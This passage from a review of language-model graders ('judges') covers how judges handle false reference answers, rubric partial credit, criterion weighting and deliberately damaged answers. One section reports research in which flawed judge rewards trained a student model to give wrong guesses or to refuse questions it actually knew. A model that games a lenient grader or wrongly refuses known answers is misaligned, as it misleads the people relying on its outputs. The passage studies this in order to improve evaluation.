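| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 | 60.5 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 42.1 | 94.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1 | 23.1 | 97.3 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 14.7 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 94.4 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 99.8 | 96.4 |

GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched a random false reference exactly or almost exactly. Qwen 2.5 72B more often made the opposite error, accepting 77% of the true answers even though they contradicted the reference.

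A judge was more likely to ignore the reference when its own belief was stronger. Accuracy fell further when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It fell less on questions about facts that change quickly, where a model has less reason to be sure. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, accuracy barely fell.

The prompt also affected accuracy. On SciQ, GPT-4o was 48.7 points less accurate with random false references than with true ones. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference narrowed the gap to 34.1 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning widened it to 66.2 and a grading prompt from earlier research widened it to 74.3. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead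 of the reference. However, reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible false references on all four question sets, and for random ones on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. Their comparisons between smaller and larger models of the same family fit this conclusion, but their strongest judge, GPT-5, is an exception, losing at most 2.8 points of accuracy on any question set. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random references, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The reasoning version of a much smaller Qwen model still lost 40 points there, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

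### Why the physics judges followed false solutions

In the Durham experiments, the judges mostly followed a falsified solution, which seems to contradict these results. But the two studies score the same behavior in opposite ways. When a judge rejects a true answer because the reference is false, Yeadon and colleagues count this as an error, while Lee and colleagues count it as the correct verdict.

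The two studies also tested different combinations of answer and reference. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, most of the error came from right answers that the judges compared with false solutions. Given this combination in Lee and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o rejected between 85.5 and 99.5% of the right answers and GPT-5 between 91.8 and 99.3%, so both followed the false reference in most cases. GPT-4o ignored the false reference mainly when the answer matched it. Such matches would have been rare among Yeadon and colleagues' answers, so they could hardly have observed this. A judge that rejects an answer whenever either the answer or the reference looks wrong would produce both results.

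This doesn't explain why judges like Qwen 2.5 72B accepted most of the true science answers despite the false reference. The kind of question probably does. A basic science fact may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, but the answer to a particular exam calculation usually doesn't appear at all. Unless the model works out the answer, it has no strong belief that would contradict the solution. The physics judges returned only a mark, and the results of tests that added reasoning only partly fit this explanation.

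The falsified physics solutions were also harder to notice than an unrelated name. A solution of 42 kJ in place of 4.2 kJ has the right unit and looks like an answer to the question, so it resembles a plausible false reference more than a random one. The strict physics prompt may also have strengthened the influence of the falsified solutions.

Krumdick and colleagues gave judges wrong references for finance and mathematics questions, many of which require a calculation. The judges mostly followed the references and rejected right answers, but sometimes a judge identified the reference as wrong and graded the answer correctly. No study has varied the question, the prompt and the strength of belief together for the same judges, so how much each contributes is uncertain. However, a judge seems more likely to overrule a reference when it can recall a fact than when it would have to calculate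 a value.

### Wrong answers accepted despite a correct reference

In ordinary grading the reference is usually right, so the important error is accepting an answer that contradicts it. Lee and colleagues also measured this error, by pairing true references with false answers. The table gives the false-positive rate for the plausible false answers on two of their sets. NQ-Open consists of general questions that people typed into a search engine.

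| Judge | NQ-Open, false answers accepted | SciQ, false answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 16.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 53.5% |

How often false answers are accepted therefore depends heavily on the judge, even when the right answer is in the prompt. Model size is a poor predictor of reliability, since Qwen 2.5 72B accepted more false answers on both sets than the 7B version, which accepted 4.1% and 12.3%. GPT-5 accepted fewer than 5% of false answers on all four sets, whether the answers were random or plausible.

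Most of these answers are names and facts. Lee and colleagues break the rates down by question set rather than by type of answer, so the rate for numbers could be quite different. Two numbers in the same unit should be easier to compare than two descriptions of a scientific process. But unit conversions and tolerances make the task harder, and a judge could miss a misplaced decimal point because it changes very little of the text.

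*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a less favorable result for a judge with a reference. On 500 test pairs, its balanced accuracy was 0.919. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it catches. The judge accepted 95.6% of the right answers and wrongly flagged 4.4%, which implies that it caught 2 × 0.919 − 0.956 = 0.882 of the wrong ones and missed about 12%. With neither a reference nor background knowledge, balanced accuracy was 0.645, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

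According to the paper, part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a right answer repeats the reference. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, each with a single correct answer, the most precise check measured in the paper was a program that compared the output with the answer key. This favors having a program compare the numbers wherever it can reliably extract them, and using the judge for the working. A reference does harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. In tests with summaries, it led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors.

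Some judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a judge and human raters marked the same answers by GPT-4o. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the humans considered right, for example because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. It accepted about 3% of those they considered wrong (0.9% of all answers, compared with 27.1% that it correctly rejected). Marking legal answers takes a different skill from comparing values, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the same judge would miss a wrong number.

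When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges wrong references, almost every answer should have conflicted with them, yet the judges still accepted some. In most of the cases the researchers analyzed, the judge had made a reasoning error, such as stating that the answer agreed with the reference when it did not. A judge can make this kind of mistake whether the reference is true or false, even without a strong belief about the right answer.

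A judge could also accept a wrong number because it had reached the same number itself. Two results suggest that a correct reference usually prevents this. An expert reference raised GPT-4o's agreement with experts from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions it could not answer itself. Lee and colleagues found that judges were about equally accurate whether the reference was their own wrong answer or the correct answer that contradicted it. The judges were probably less confident in the answers they got wrong, which would make them more likely to follow a reference that disagreed. A judge that is confident in its wrong answer could be less likely to follow the reference.

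### What a model learns from a judge's mistakes

Developers who use a judge's verdicts as a training reward can pass its mistakes on to another model. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The questions were factual, not numerical, and the judges had a reference answer only in a comparison condition.

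The model being trained, called the student, either answered a question or replied that it didn't know. It received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for saying it didn't know. In each round, the student produced eight replies per question, and training made the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Accepting a wrong answer therefore had the same effect on training as accepting a right one.

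Each judge returned a probability that the answer was correct, and by default accepted the answer if that probability was above 0.5. At that threshold, the judges accepted 18 to 55% of the students' wrong answers on PopQA. Yue and Vance also tested stricter thresholds, including one at which each judge accepted only about 35% of all answers. The table gives the error rates for Llama's answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, default | Right answers rejected, default | Wrong answers accepted, strict | Right answers rejected, strict |
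|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49% | 13% | 2% | 56% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 6% | 2% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31% | 25% | 2% | 57% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21% | 20% | 3% | 59% |

A simple calculation explains why a lenient judge encourages guessing. Suppose the student's answer is right with probability p, the judge rejects a share g of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, and these shares are the same for every question. The expected reward for answering is

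p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

With a perfect judge, the expected score for answering is p, so answering scores higher than not answering if the student is right more than half the time. With the Qwen judge's default error rates, g = 0.13 and f = 0.49, answering is better once p exceeds about 0.03. With its strict rates, answering is never better, because even a student that is always right would average only 0.44. Real error rates vary between questions, so students trained with the strict judge still answered some of them.

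The experiments broadly fit this calculation. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the Qwen judge at its default threshold, compared with 11 when Yue and Vance trained it with an answer key. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The student had therefore mostly memorized individual wrong answers rather than learned to give the kind that its judge accepted.

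Raising the threshold removed most false positives but also made the judge reject many right answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a smaller share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. Llama answered correctly 83% of the time, so a judge that accepts 35% of its answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones, however well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

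These rejections did affect Llama's answers to new questions when they were concentrated on one kind of question. The training set included twelve questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that Llama had answered correctly. The strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said it didn't know when asked about 98% of the former-state capitals that it had previously known and that weren't in the training set. It still knew most of them, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

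To test whether the twelve verdicts had caused this, Yue and Vance changed only those verdicts. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, the refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. A developer could easily miss the damage, because overall accuracy and the overall share of refusals were much the same as after training with equally strict random rejections.

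Giving the judge the reference avoided both problems. At the default threshold, students trained with a Qwen judge that saw the reference never refused to give a former-state capital they had known. On new PopQA questions, Llama scored 85.9 out of 100 after training with that judge and 81.7 after training with the same judge without references. The score gives full credit for right answers and half credit for refusals.

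It is unclear how far these results apply to calculations. If they do, a student rewarded for answering 42 kJ would mostly repeat that value for the same question and not make tenfold errors elsewhere. A judge that regularly rejected correct answers to one type of calculation could do wider damage by teaching the student to avoid that type. Yue and Vance used a training penalty that kept the students close to their original behavior. Without it, 22 to 94% of the students' answers to new questions changed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by half.

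## Mathematics exams that give points for method

In a mathematics exam, a solution with a wrong final number can earn a high mark even when the judge notices the error, because most of the points are for the working. Examiners allocate points this way because they want to find out what a student understands, and a single arithmetic slip is weak evidence about that.

### A calculus answer scored line by line

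*Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (Dakshit and Sinha Roy, 2025) describes a rubric that mathematics faculty used to grade calculus exams. The final answer is worth only 10% of the points. The right method and setup earn up to 30%, carrying them out up to 40%, and notation and clarity up to 10% each. Full credit requires a correct answer, but the rubric typically gives 80 to 90% for sound work with a minor arithmetic or sign error, and 40 to 60% for the right method with significant errors.

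Suppose a student must integrate 6x(x² + 1)² from 0 to 1. The correct answer is 7. The student substitutes u = x² + 1, which turns the problem into the integral of 3u² from 1 to 2, and correctly finds u³. The student then has to calculate 2³ − 1³, but takes 2³ to be 6 and reports 5. Dakshit and Sinha Roy give a ten-point breakdown for integrals of this kind.

| Item | Available | Earned | Reason |
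|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and setup | 3 | 3 | Both correct |
| Integration steps | 4 | 3 or 4 | Correct except for 2³ = 6 |
| Final answer | 1 | 0 | 5 instead of 7 |
| Notation | 1 | 1 | Limits changed to match u |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | Every step shown |
| Total | 10 | 8 or 9 | |

A student who made one such slip in every answer would score 80 to 90% on the exam with every final answer wrong. A student who wrote only "7" would earn at most a point or so, because under the rubric a correct final answer earns no point if the work is largely wrong. Grading only the final answer would give the bare 7 ten points and the worked answer none.

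### One slip, one deduction

If the grader deducts one point for 2³ = 6 and another for the 5 that follows from it, the worked answer earns eight points instead of nine. Examiners in German law exams may not count an error twice in this way, as Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers. A follow-on error is a step that is wrong only because of an earlier decision, and the examiner decides how much it still affects the mark. Many mathematics and physics examiners follow a similar convention, usually called carrying an error forward. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) recommends writing the rules for it into the rubric before a model starts grading.

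Under such a rule, a result criterion requires only that the final value follow correctly from the student's earlier values, even if that value is wrong. The answer of 5 meets this criterion because 6 − 1 is 5.

The effect is larger when a question has several parts. Suppose the first part asks for the heat in the water example, and the second asks how long a 50 W heater takes to supply it. A student who found 42 kJ instead of 4.2 kJ loses a point in the first part. In the second, the student correctly calculates 840 seconds from that value and should get full marks under the rule, even though the reference answer is 84 seconds.

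A judge that only compares the answer with the reference would reject an answer that is wrong only because of an earlier error. To apply the rule for follow-on errors, the judge has to redo the second calculation with the student's value, and no reference answer includes that result. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested an automatic grader of legal answers on follow-on errors.

### Strict and liberal instructions

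The instructions to the judge can change the marks even if the rubric stays the same. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six commercial models grade 28 discrete mathematics exams, each with seven open questions on topics such as proofs, probability and shortest paths.

The models graded every exam under two policies. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy gave credit for valid mathematical ideas despite imperfect notation, wording or presentation, but didn't allow the model to infer reasoning that wasn't there. The table gives the average difference from the human marks, in points.

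| Model | Per question, strict | Per question, liberal | Whole exam, strict | Whole exam, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

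All six models' marks were closer to the human marks under the liberal policy, but still not very close. The published figures imply that the human totals spanned only about 30 points, so an average error of eight points is large. Even the best models matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of answers.

The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after early runs under the strict one had been too harsh. Almost any instruction that raised the marks would have reduced the error. The figures for Claude Opus fit this explanation. Its marks were off by an average of 2.52 points on each of seven questions, so its exam totals could be off by at most 17.6 points on average. The actual average was 16.29, so its errors within an exam must have been mostly in the same direction, presumably with marks that were too low.

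The liberal policy raised the marks but did not consistently improve the ranking of the students. The correlation between the model's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.48 to 0.46 for Claude Opus. The policy seems to have done more to correct the general level of the marks than to improve the models' ability to tell good work from bad.

The liberal policy allowed for imperfect notation, wording and presentation, and gave credit for incomplete but valid reasoning. It did not explicitly allow for a wrong final value, although Sapkota and Murshed note that an answer with one may deserve substantial partial credit. They compare marks rather than types of error, so it is unclear how many points, if any, answers with wrong numbers gained under the policy.

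To prevent undeserved credit, they recommend that a judge award points only when it can identify a passage in the answer that supports the criterion. This should stop a judge from inventing missing steps, but it does little to catch wrong numbers because, as Nagl points out, a judge can quote a real passage that doesn't meet the criterion.

### The higher of two scores

A grading system can also be lenient because of how it combines scores. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, usually transcribed the handwriting and then graded the transcription. Teaching assistants still assigned the official grades.

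For most questions, the model graded each answer twice in separate calls. One call used a fixed rubric, which assigns points to particular steps. The other used a flexible rubric, which assesses whether the reasoning is coherent and allows unusual methods. The system kept the higher score.

One three-point question asks for the sum of an infinite series, which is 4/243. The fixed rubric gives one point for finding the ratio between successive terms, one for the first term, and one for the summation and final value. A student who sets up the problem perfectly but gets the wrong final value through a minor arithmetic slip still gets half of the last point. The total is 2.5 out of 3, or 83%, which is within the range that Dakshit and Sinha Roy consider usual.

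Taking the higher of the two rubric scores can correct unfair deductions. One student left the sum as an unsimplified fraction equal to 4/243 and used some confusing notation. The answer earned two points under the fixed rubric and three under the flexible one, and the teaching assistant also gave it three. Yu and colleagues compared the scoring rules on two quizzes in each course. On average, the higher score was closer to the teaching assistants' marks than the score from either rubric alone. One likely reason is that the system tended to mark harshly. Over 3,945 answers, its marks averaged 0.40 points below the teaching assistants'.

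The drawback is that one mistaken call is enough to give a wrong answer too many points. If each call misses a wrong final value 10% of the time and the two calls make their mistakes independently, at least one of them misses the error 19% of the time. Both calls usually use the same model and transcription, so their mistakes probably overlap and the rate would be between 10% and 19%.

Yu and colleagues point out that the flexible rubric sometimes gives a lower score than the fixed one when the steps don't fit together or the number is wrong. But the system keeps the higher of the two scores, so the lower one has no effect.

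Their agreement figures don't show how often wrong numbers went unpenalized. Depending on the quiz, 68 to 86% of the model's marks were within one point of the teaching assistant's. On the series question, a model that missed every minor slip in the final value would give those answers only half a point too much, so its marks would still count as within one point.

Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of the system's evaluations and found 10.67% of them incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the system mainly erred by penalizing valid methods that the rubric didn't list and by being too lenient toward explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained wrong reasoning. The leniency is a particular problem for method credit, because an answer can look like the expected method without applying it correctly.

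### Misread digits and miscopied digits

The final answer is especially easy to misread because students wrote it in a separate box, where the model had little surrounding work to help it interpret an unclear digit. Yu and colleagues therefore told the judge not to deduct points for a "small numerical/character discrepancy likely caused by OCR" (the automatic reading of the handwriting) if the working clearly supported the correct value.

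This instruction could also let a wrong number through, though this is an inference from the wording, and Yu and colleagues document no such case. Suppose one student correctly works out 4.2 kJ but copies it into the box as 42 kJ. Another writes 4.2 kJ in the box, but the model that transcribes the page misses the decimal point. The judge receives the same text in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. A tolerant judge would give the first student full marks for a wrong final answer, while a strict one would take points from the second even though the answer was right.

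The risk is limited, because the working must support the correct value. A student who reaches 42 kJ in the working should still lose credit. A teacher who cares mainly about method may accept an occasional copying error, but such an error would matter more in a test of whether the reported number is safe to use. Showing the judge an image of the box would help. Yu and colleagues plan to send an answer to a person when the work clearly supports a correct result but the judge withholds full credit. That would catch unfair deductions, but not undeserved full marks.

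They do document another way for a wrong number to go unnoticed. One student ended a limit problem with 3 + 2 = 6. The model transcribed the page three times and once changed the line to 3 + 2 = 5, which is the correct answer. A judge that reads only this transcription can't find the mistake, whatever the rubric.

When told not to correct errors, the model stopped doing so in repeated runs on the same page, but it still made unwanted corrections in fewer than 2% of samples. The rate among wrong answers could be higher, since only those can be corrected. For example, if a fifth of the answers were wrong, an overall rate of 2% would mean the model had corrected 10% of the wrong ones.

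### Twenty-two criteria for one problem

A rubric with many small criteria specifies what each step and number is worth, but it also gives the judge more to track. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on exams from 252 students at ETH Zurich. Their judge was GPT-4-32k, now several generations old.

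For the first problem, they divided 15 points among 22 criteria. Five of the criteria are for the results of the problem's parts. These are worth half a point each, and together they make up 17% of the total. A student who got all five results wrong through slips in the last step could still earn 12.5 points.

The judge had to mark all 22 criteria in a single response. It often left one out or awarded more points than were available, so the grading program had to repeat the request. When the judge instead compared each part with a sample solution, it failed less often but tended to miss details. When it gave one mark for the whole problem, it rarely failed to return a usable mark but often added up the points for the parts incorrectly.

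These failures are mostly bookkeeping errors, so they don't show that finer criteria made the judge worse at physics. Asking the judge about each criterion separately and adding up the points with a program avoids many of them.

The judge also had trouble scoring the criteria separately. Its marks for different steps rose and fell together much more than the teaching assistants' did. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest that it formed an overall impression and could only partly distinguish a correct step from an incorrect one. If so, good working can raise the mark for a wrong result.

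In the published grading example, the teaching assistants gave a student no credit for the result of the first part, which was worth half a point. The language model judge gave the full half point in six of ten runs and averaged 0.39 points. The criterion described the calculation but didn't state its result, so the judge had to work out that the answer should be about 62.2 kW. For another value, the teaching assistants gave half a point and the judge averaged 0.25. The judge's average total for the problem was still almost identical to the teaching assistants', because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

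Making criteria clearer may help more than adding new ones. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments*, a judge gave credit for the shape of a thermodynamic diagram even though the curves bent the wrong way. After the researchers wrote a more detailed rubric, the judge stopped doing this in the cases they had already identified. The new rubric may work less well on errors they didn't know about.

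### Criteria that don't add up to the mark

Scoring each criterion in a separate call can create a different problem when one criterion depends on another. In the chemistry exams that Rao and Callison-Burch used, one question has separate criteria for a full explanation, worth two points, and a partial one, worth one point. In one run, the judge agreed with the human graders on the partial explanation for only five of 32 students, mostly because it gave credit that the humans had withheld.

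The human graders probably treated the criteria for full and partial explanations as alternatives, because the highest score any student received equals the sum of all criteria except the one for a partial explanation. A judge that sees only the partial criterion can reasonably decide that a full explanation meets it too, and the student then gets points twice for the same work. A rubric for method credit should therefore specify which criteria exclude each other.

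Human graders don't always follow the criteria either. Another question in the same exams asks about chemical bonding rather than a calculation, and is worth nine points across seven criteria. The graders flagged 15 answers as correct overall. Thirteen of these received all nine points, yet the data records all seven criteria as unmet for each of the 13.

Rao and Callison-Burch explain that the graders assessed these 13 answers as a whole. The students got their marks, but recalculating their scores from the criteria gives zero. A judge that correctly marks all seven criteria as met would also appear to make seven false positives on each answer, or 91 in all. An apparent case of undeserved credit can therefore be an error in the human data.

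### When the number is the purpose

Method credit suits an exam because a final answer alone is limited evidence of what a student understands. Scoring only the result also rewards guessing. On a ten-point question with four possible answers, a random guess earns 2.5 points on average if only the result counts, but 0.25 if the result is worth one point.

The case for giving points for method is even stronger in law, where a question may have several defensible answers. According to Nagl, German examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, but they may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. Good answers then differ from poor ones largely in their reasoning.

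A calculation usually has one right value, and some people need that value more than the reasoning. A correct method doesn't protect a patient whose calculated radiation dose is ten times too high. A benchmark that gives that calculation nine points out of ten may measure the model's knowledge of medical physics fairly well, but its score is a poor guide to whether the result is safe to use.

Written working can also be weaker evidence of understanding when a language model produces it. Dakshit and Sinha Roy found that models often wrote fluent calculus solutions with conceptual errors, and the judge at Irvine was sometimes too lenient toward such answers. A rubric that gives 90% of the points to method and presentation relies heavily on a judgment that is harder to check than whether two numbers match. When the purpose of a task is to produce a number, it is safer to require the right value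 for a pass and report the method score separately, since it can still help explain what went wrong.

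## Criterion weights and deliberately damaged answers

Many rubrics for AI answers weight every criterion equally, without anyone deciding which criteria matter most. A wrong answer can then outscore a right one even if the judge marks every criterion correctly.

### A wrong capital with a friendly closing

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris. The other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it gets the higher score when all criteria have equal weight.

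For a rubric with three criteria, the last two columns show each criterion's share of the total, first with equal weights and then with most of the weight on the city criterion.

| Criterion | Right answer | Wrong answer | Equal weights | City worth 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Paris | Met | Not met | 33.3% | 80% |
| Has a heading | Not met | Met | 33.3% | 10% |
| Has a friendly closing | Not met | Met | 33.3% | 10% |

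With equal weights, the right answer scores 33% and the wrong one 67%. When the city criterion is worth 80% of the total, the right answer scores 80% and the wrong one 20%, even though the verdict on each criterion is the same.

The essential criterion must carry more than half the total weight to guarantee that a right answer meeting no other criterion outscores a wrong one. In a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, nine for style and one for naming the correct city, such an answer would score 10%, while a wrong answer that met all the style criteria would score 90%. Giving the city criterion 80% of the weight would put the right answer ahead, but the wrong answer would still earn 20% for style, and a benchmark that averages scores would count those points.

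Yang and colleagues also describe rubrics in which several criteria reward the same property. In their example, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. If the rubric had one criterion for benefits, one for drawbacks and three for the recommendation, the better answer would lose three points to two, but it would win two to one if the recommendation counted only once.

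Overlapping criteria can also raise the score of a wrong calculation. A rubric for the heating question might ask whether the answer chooses the right formula, whether it relates heat to mass and temperature rise, and whether it sets up the calculation correctly. An answer that writes down the formula with the right values meets all three. If the only other criterion is the final value and all criteria have equal weight, the 42 kJ answer scores 75%. Merging the three overlapping criteria into one would reduce its score to 50%. An examiner might want method to count for 75%, but here it does so only because the criteria overlap.

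### Weights from comparisons between criteria

Yang and colleagues estimate better weights by having a language model compare the criteria two at a time. The model is given the question and the whole rubric but none of the answers. It picks the criterion for which a failing answer should lose more credit, or rates the two as equally important. Because models can favor whichever option comes first, it compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times.

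The comparisons fill a square table. The entry aᵢⱼ is a fixed number α, greater than 1, if criterion i is more important than criterion j. It is 1/α if criterion i is less important, and 1 if there is no clear preference. The weights are the positive numbers wᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy

Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼ = λwᵢ

for every criterion i, where λ is the largest number for which this is possible. In linear algebra, these weights form the table's principal eigenvector. A criterion gets a large weight by winning its comparisons, especially those against other heavily weighted criteria.

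In the Paris example with α = 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 if the city matters more than the heading and the closing, and those two matter equally. The right answer now wins by 60% to 40%.

If the heading also matters more than the closing, no weights can match all three comparisons exactly. The city would have to weigh three times as much as the heading and nine times as much as the closing, but in the direct comparison it weighs only three times as much as the closing. The eigenvector gives compromise weights of about 0.58 for the city, 0.28 for the heading and 0.14 for the closing, which keeps the criteria in the right order.

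Some comparisons contradict each other, for example if the model rates the city above the heading, the heading above the closing and the closing above the city. Yang and colleagues measure inconsistency by how far λ exceeds the number of criteria, because the two are equal when all the comparisons are consistent. If the inconsistency is too large, the model reassesses every pair once, and the new comparisons replace the old ones only if they are more consistent.

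The fixed ratio α limits how much weight an essential criterion can get. A criterion that beats m equally unimportant ones gets a weight of α/(α + m), so a right answer that meets nothing else wins only if α is greater than m. With α at 3 and five style criteria, an answer naming the wrong capital would still win by 62.5% to 37.5%, even if the model made every comparison correctly. Someone who writes a rubric by hand can avoid this by giving the essential criterion more than half the weight.

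### How much the weights matter in practice

Yang and colleagues tested their method on six sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was labeled. Two of the sets came with rubrics, and a model wrote the rubrics for the other four. GPT-4.1 compared the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with ties counting as half. The three columns use the same verdicts and differ only in their weights.

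| Test set | Equal weights | Weights the model assigned all at once | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

Pairwise comparisons improved on equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues chose α and the limit on inconsistency separately for each test set, which may have slightly inflated their method's results. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once helped less, and on two test sets it did worse than equal weights.

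JudgeBench comes closest to the problem of wrong numbers, because its labels reflect factual and logical correctness. The choice of judge affected accuracy there far more than the weights did. With equal weights, accuracy was 58.9% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 80.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Across five judges, the new weights added between 1.1 and 2.8 points. Equal weights can put a wrong answer first, but on these pairs wrong verdicts and missing criteria probably caused more of the misrankings than the weights did.

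The method takes many calls to the model. A rubric with ten criteria needs 90 comparisons, or 180 if the model has to reconsider each one, but the resulting weights can be reused for every answer to the same question. Yang and colleagues also warn that in fields such as healthcare the model may lack the knowledge needed to weight the criteria correctly. Someone who sets a calculation question usually knows how much the final number matters and can assign its weight directly.

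Developers who train models on rubric scores have more reason to automate the weights, since they may have too many questions to weight by hand. Yang and colleagues trained three small models this way. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, had a length-adjusted win rate of 16.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, before training. This rose to 19.1% after training with equal weights and to 23.5% with weights from comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, the length-adjusted rate rose from 42.1% to 43.7% with equal weights and to 46.4% with weights from comparisons. GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the answers, so its preferences could account for some of the gain.

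### Answers with known damage

If no criterion covers an error, changing the weights cannot penalize it. Researchers can look for such gaps by deliberately damaging an answer and checking whether its score falls.

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026), in *RubricRobustness*, deliberately damaged answers that the judges of two benchmarks had already scored. They reversed the meaning of statements, removed parts at random, or added irrelevant text. One benchmark, HealthBench, contains health questions with criteria that clinicians wrote, and the other, WildBench, covers more general questions.

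Sharma and colleagues describe the effect of damage as a slope, the rate at which the score changes as more of the answer is damaged. For reversed statements, the slope was about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had a much weaker effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%.

A steep slope can come from large losses on some damaged answers and none on others, so it doesn't show what share of them lost marks. The judge may also still miss a single error. If scores run from 0 to 1 and fall steadily with the damage, reversing one sentence in twenty would lower the average by only about 0.02 on HealthBench and 0.03 on WildBench.

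Adding irrelevant text to answers had little effect on their scores. *RubricRobustness* treats this as a failure of the graders, but they may have been correct. If a rubric has no criterion for relevance or brevity, padding an answer doesn't change which criteria it meets. The fault then lies in the rubric, as it does when a rubric has no criterion for the result.

None of the three kinds of damage consists of changing a number. Reversal comes closest, but saying that the water does not need 4.2 kJ openly contradicts the reference, whereas changing 4.2 kJ to 42 kJ leaves the sentence as plausible as before.

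In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) generated answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, and had another model insert one error into each without changing the rest of the text. Two of the thirteen error types are numerical. A dosage error recommends the right drug in the wrong amount or at the wrong times, such as 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache. A threshold error changes a target or cut-off, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80.

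The judge then scored the original and the damaged answer separately with the same rubric, using one call per criterion. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose barely changed the score. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics worked best when a criterion explicitly checked the fact in question, and worst for errors that the rubric's author couldn't have anticipated. A long medical answer may mention several doses, and a rubric written beforehand can't list the right value for each.

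Some of the inserted errors may have been harmless, so an unchanged score is not always a mistake. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of these reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

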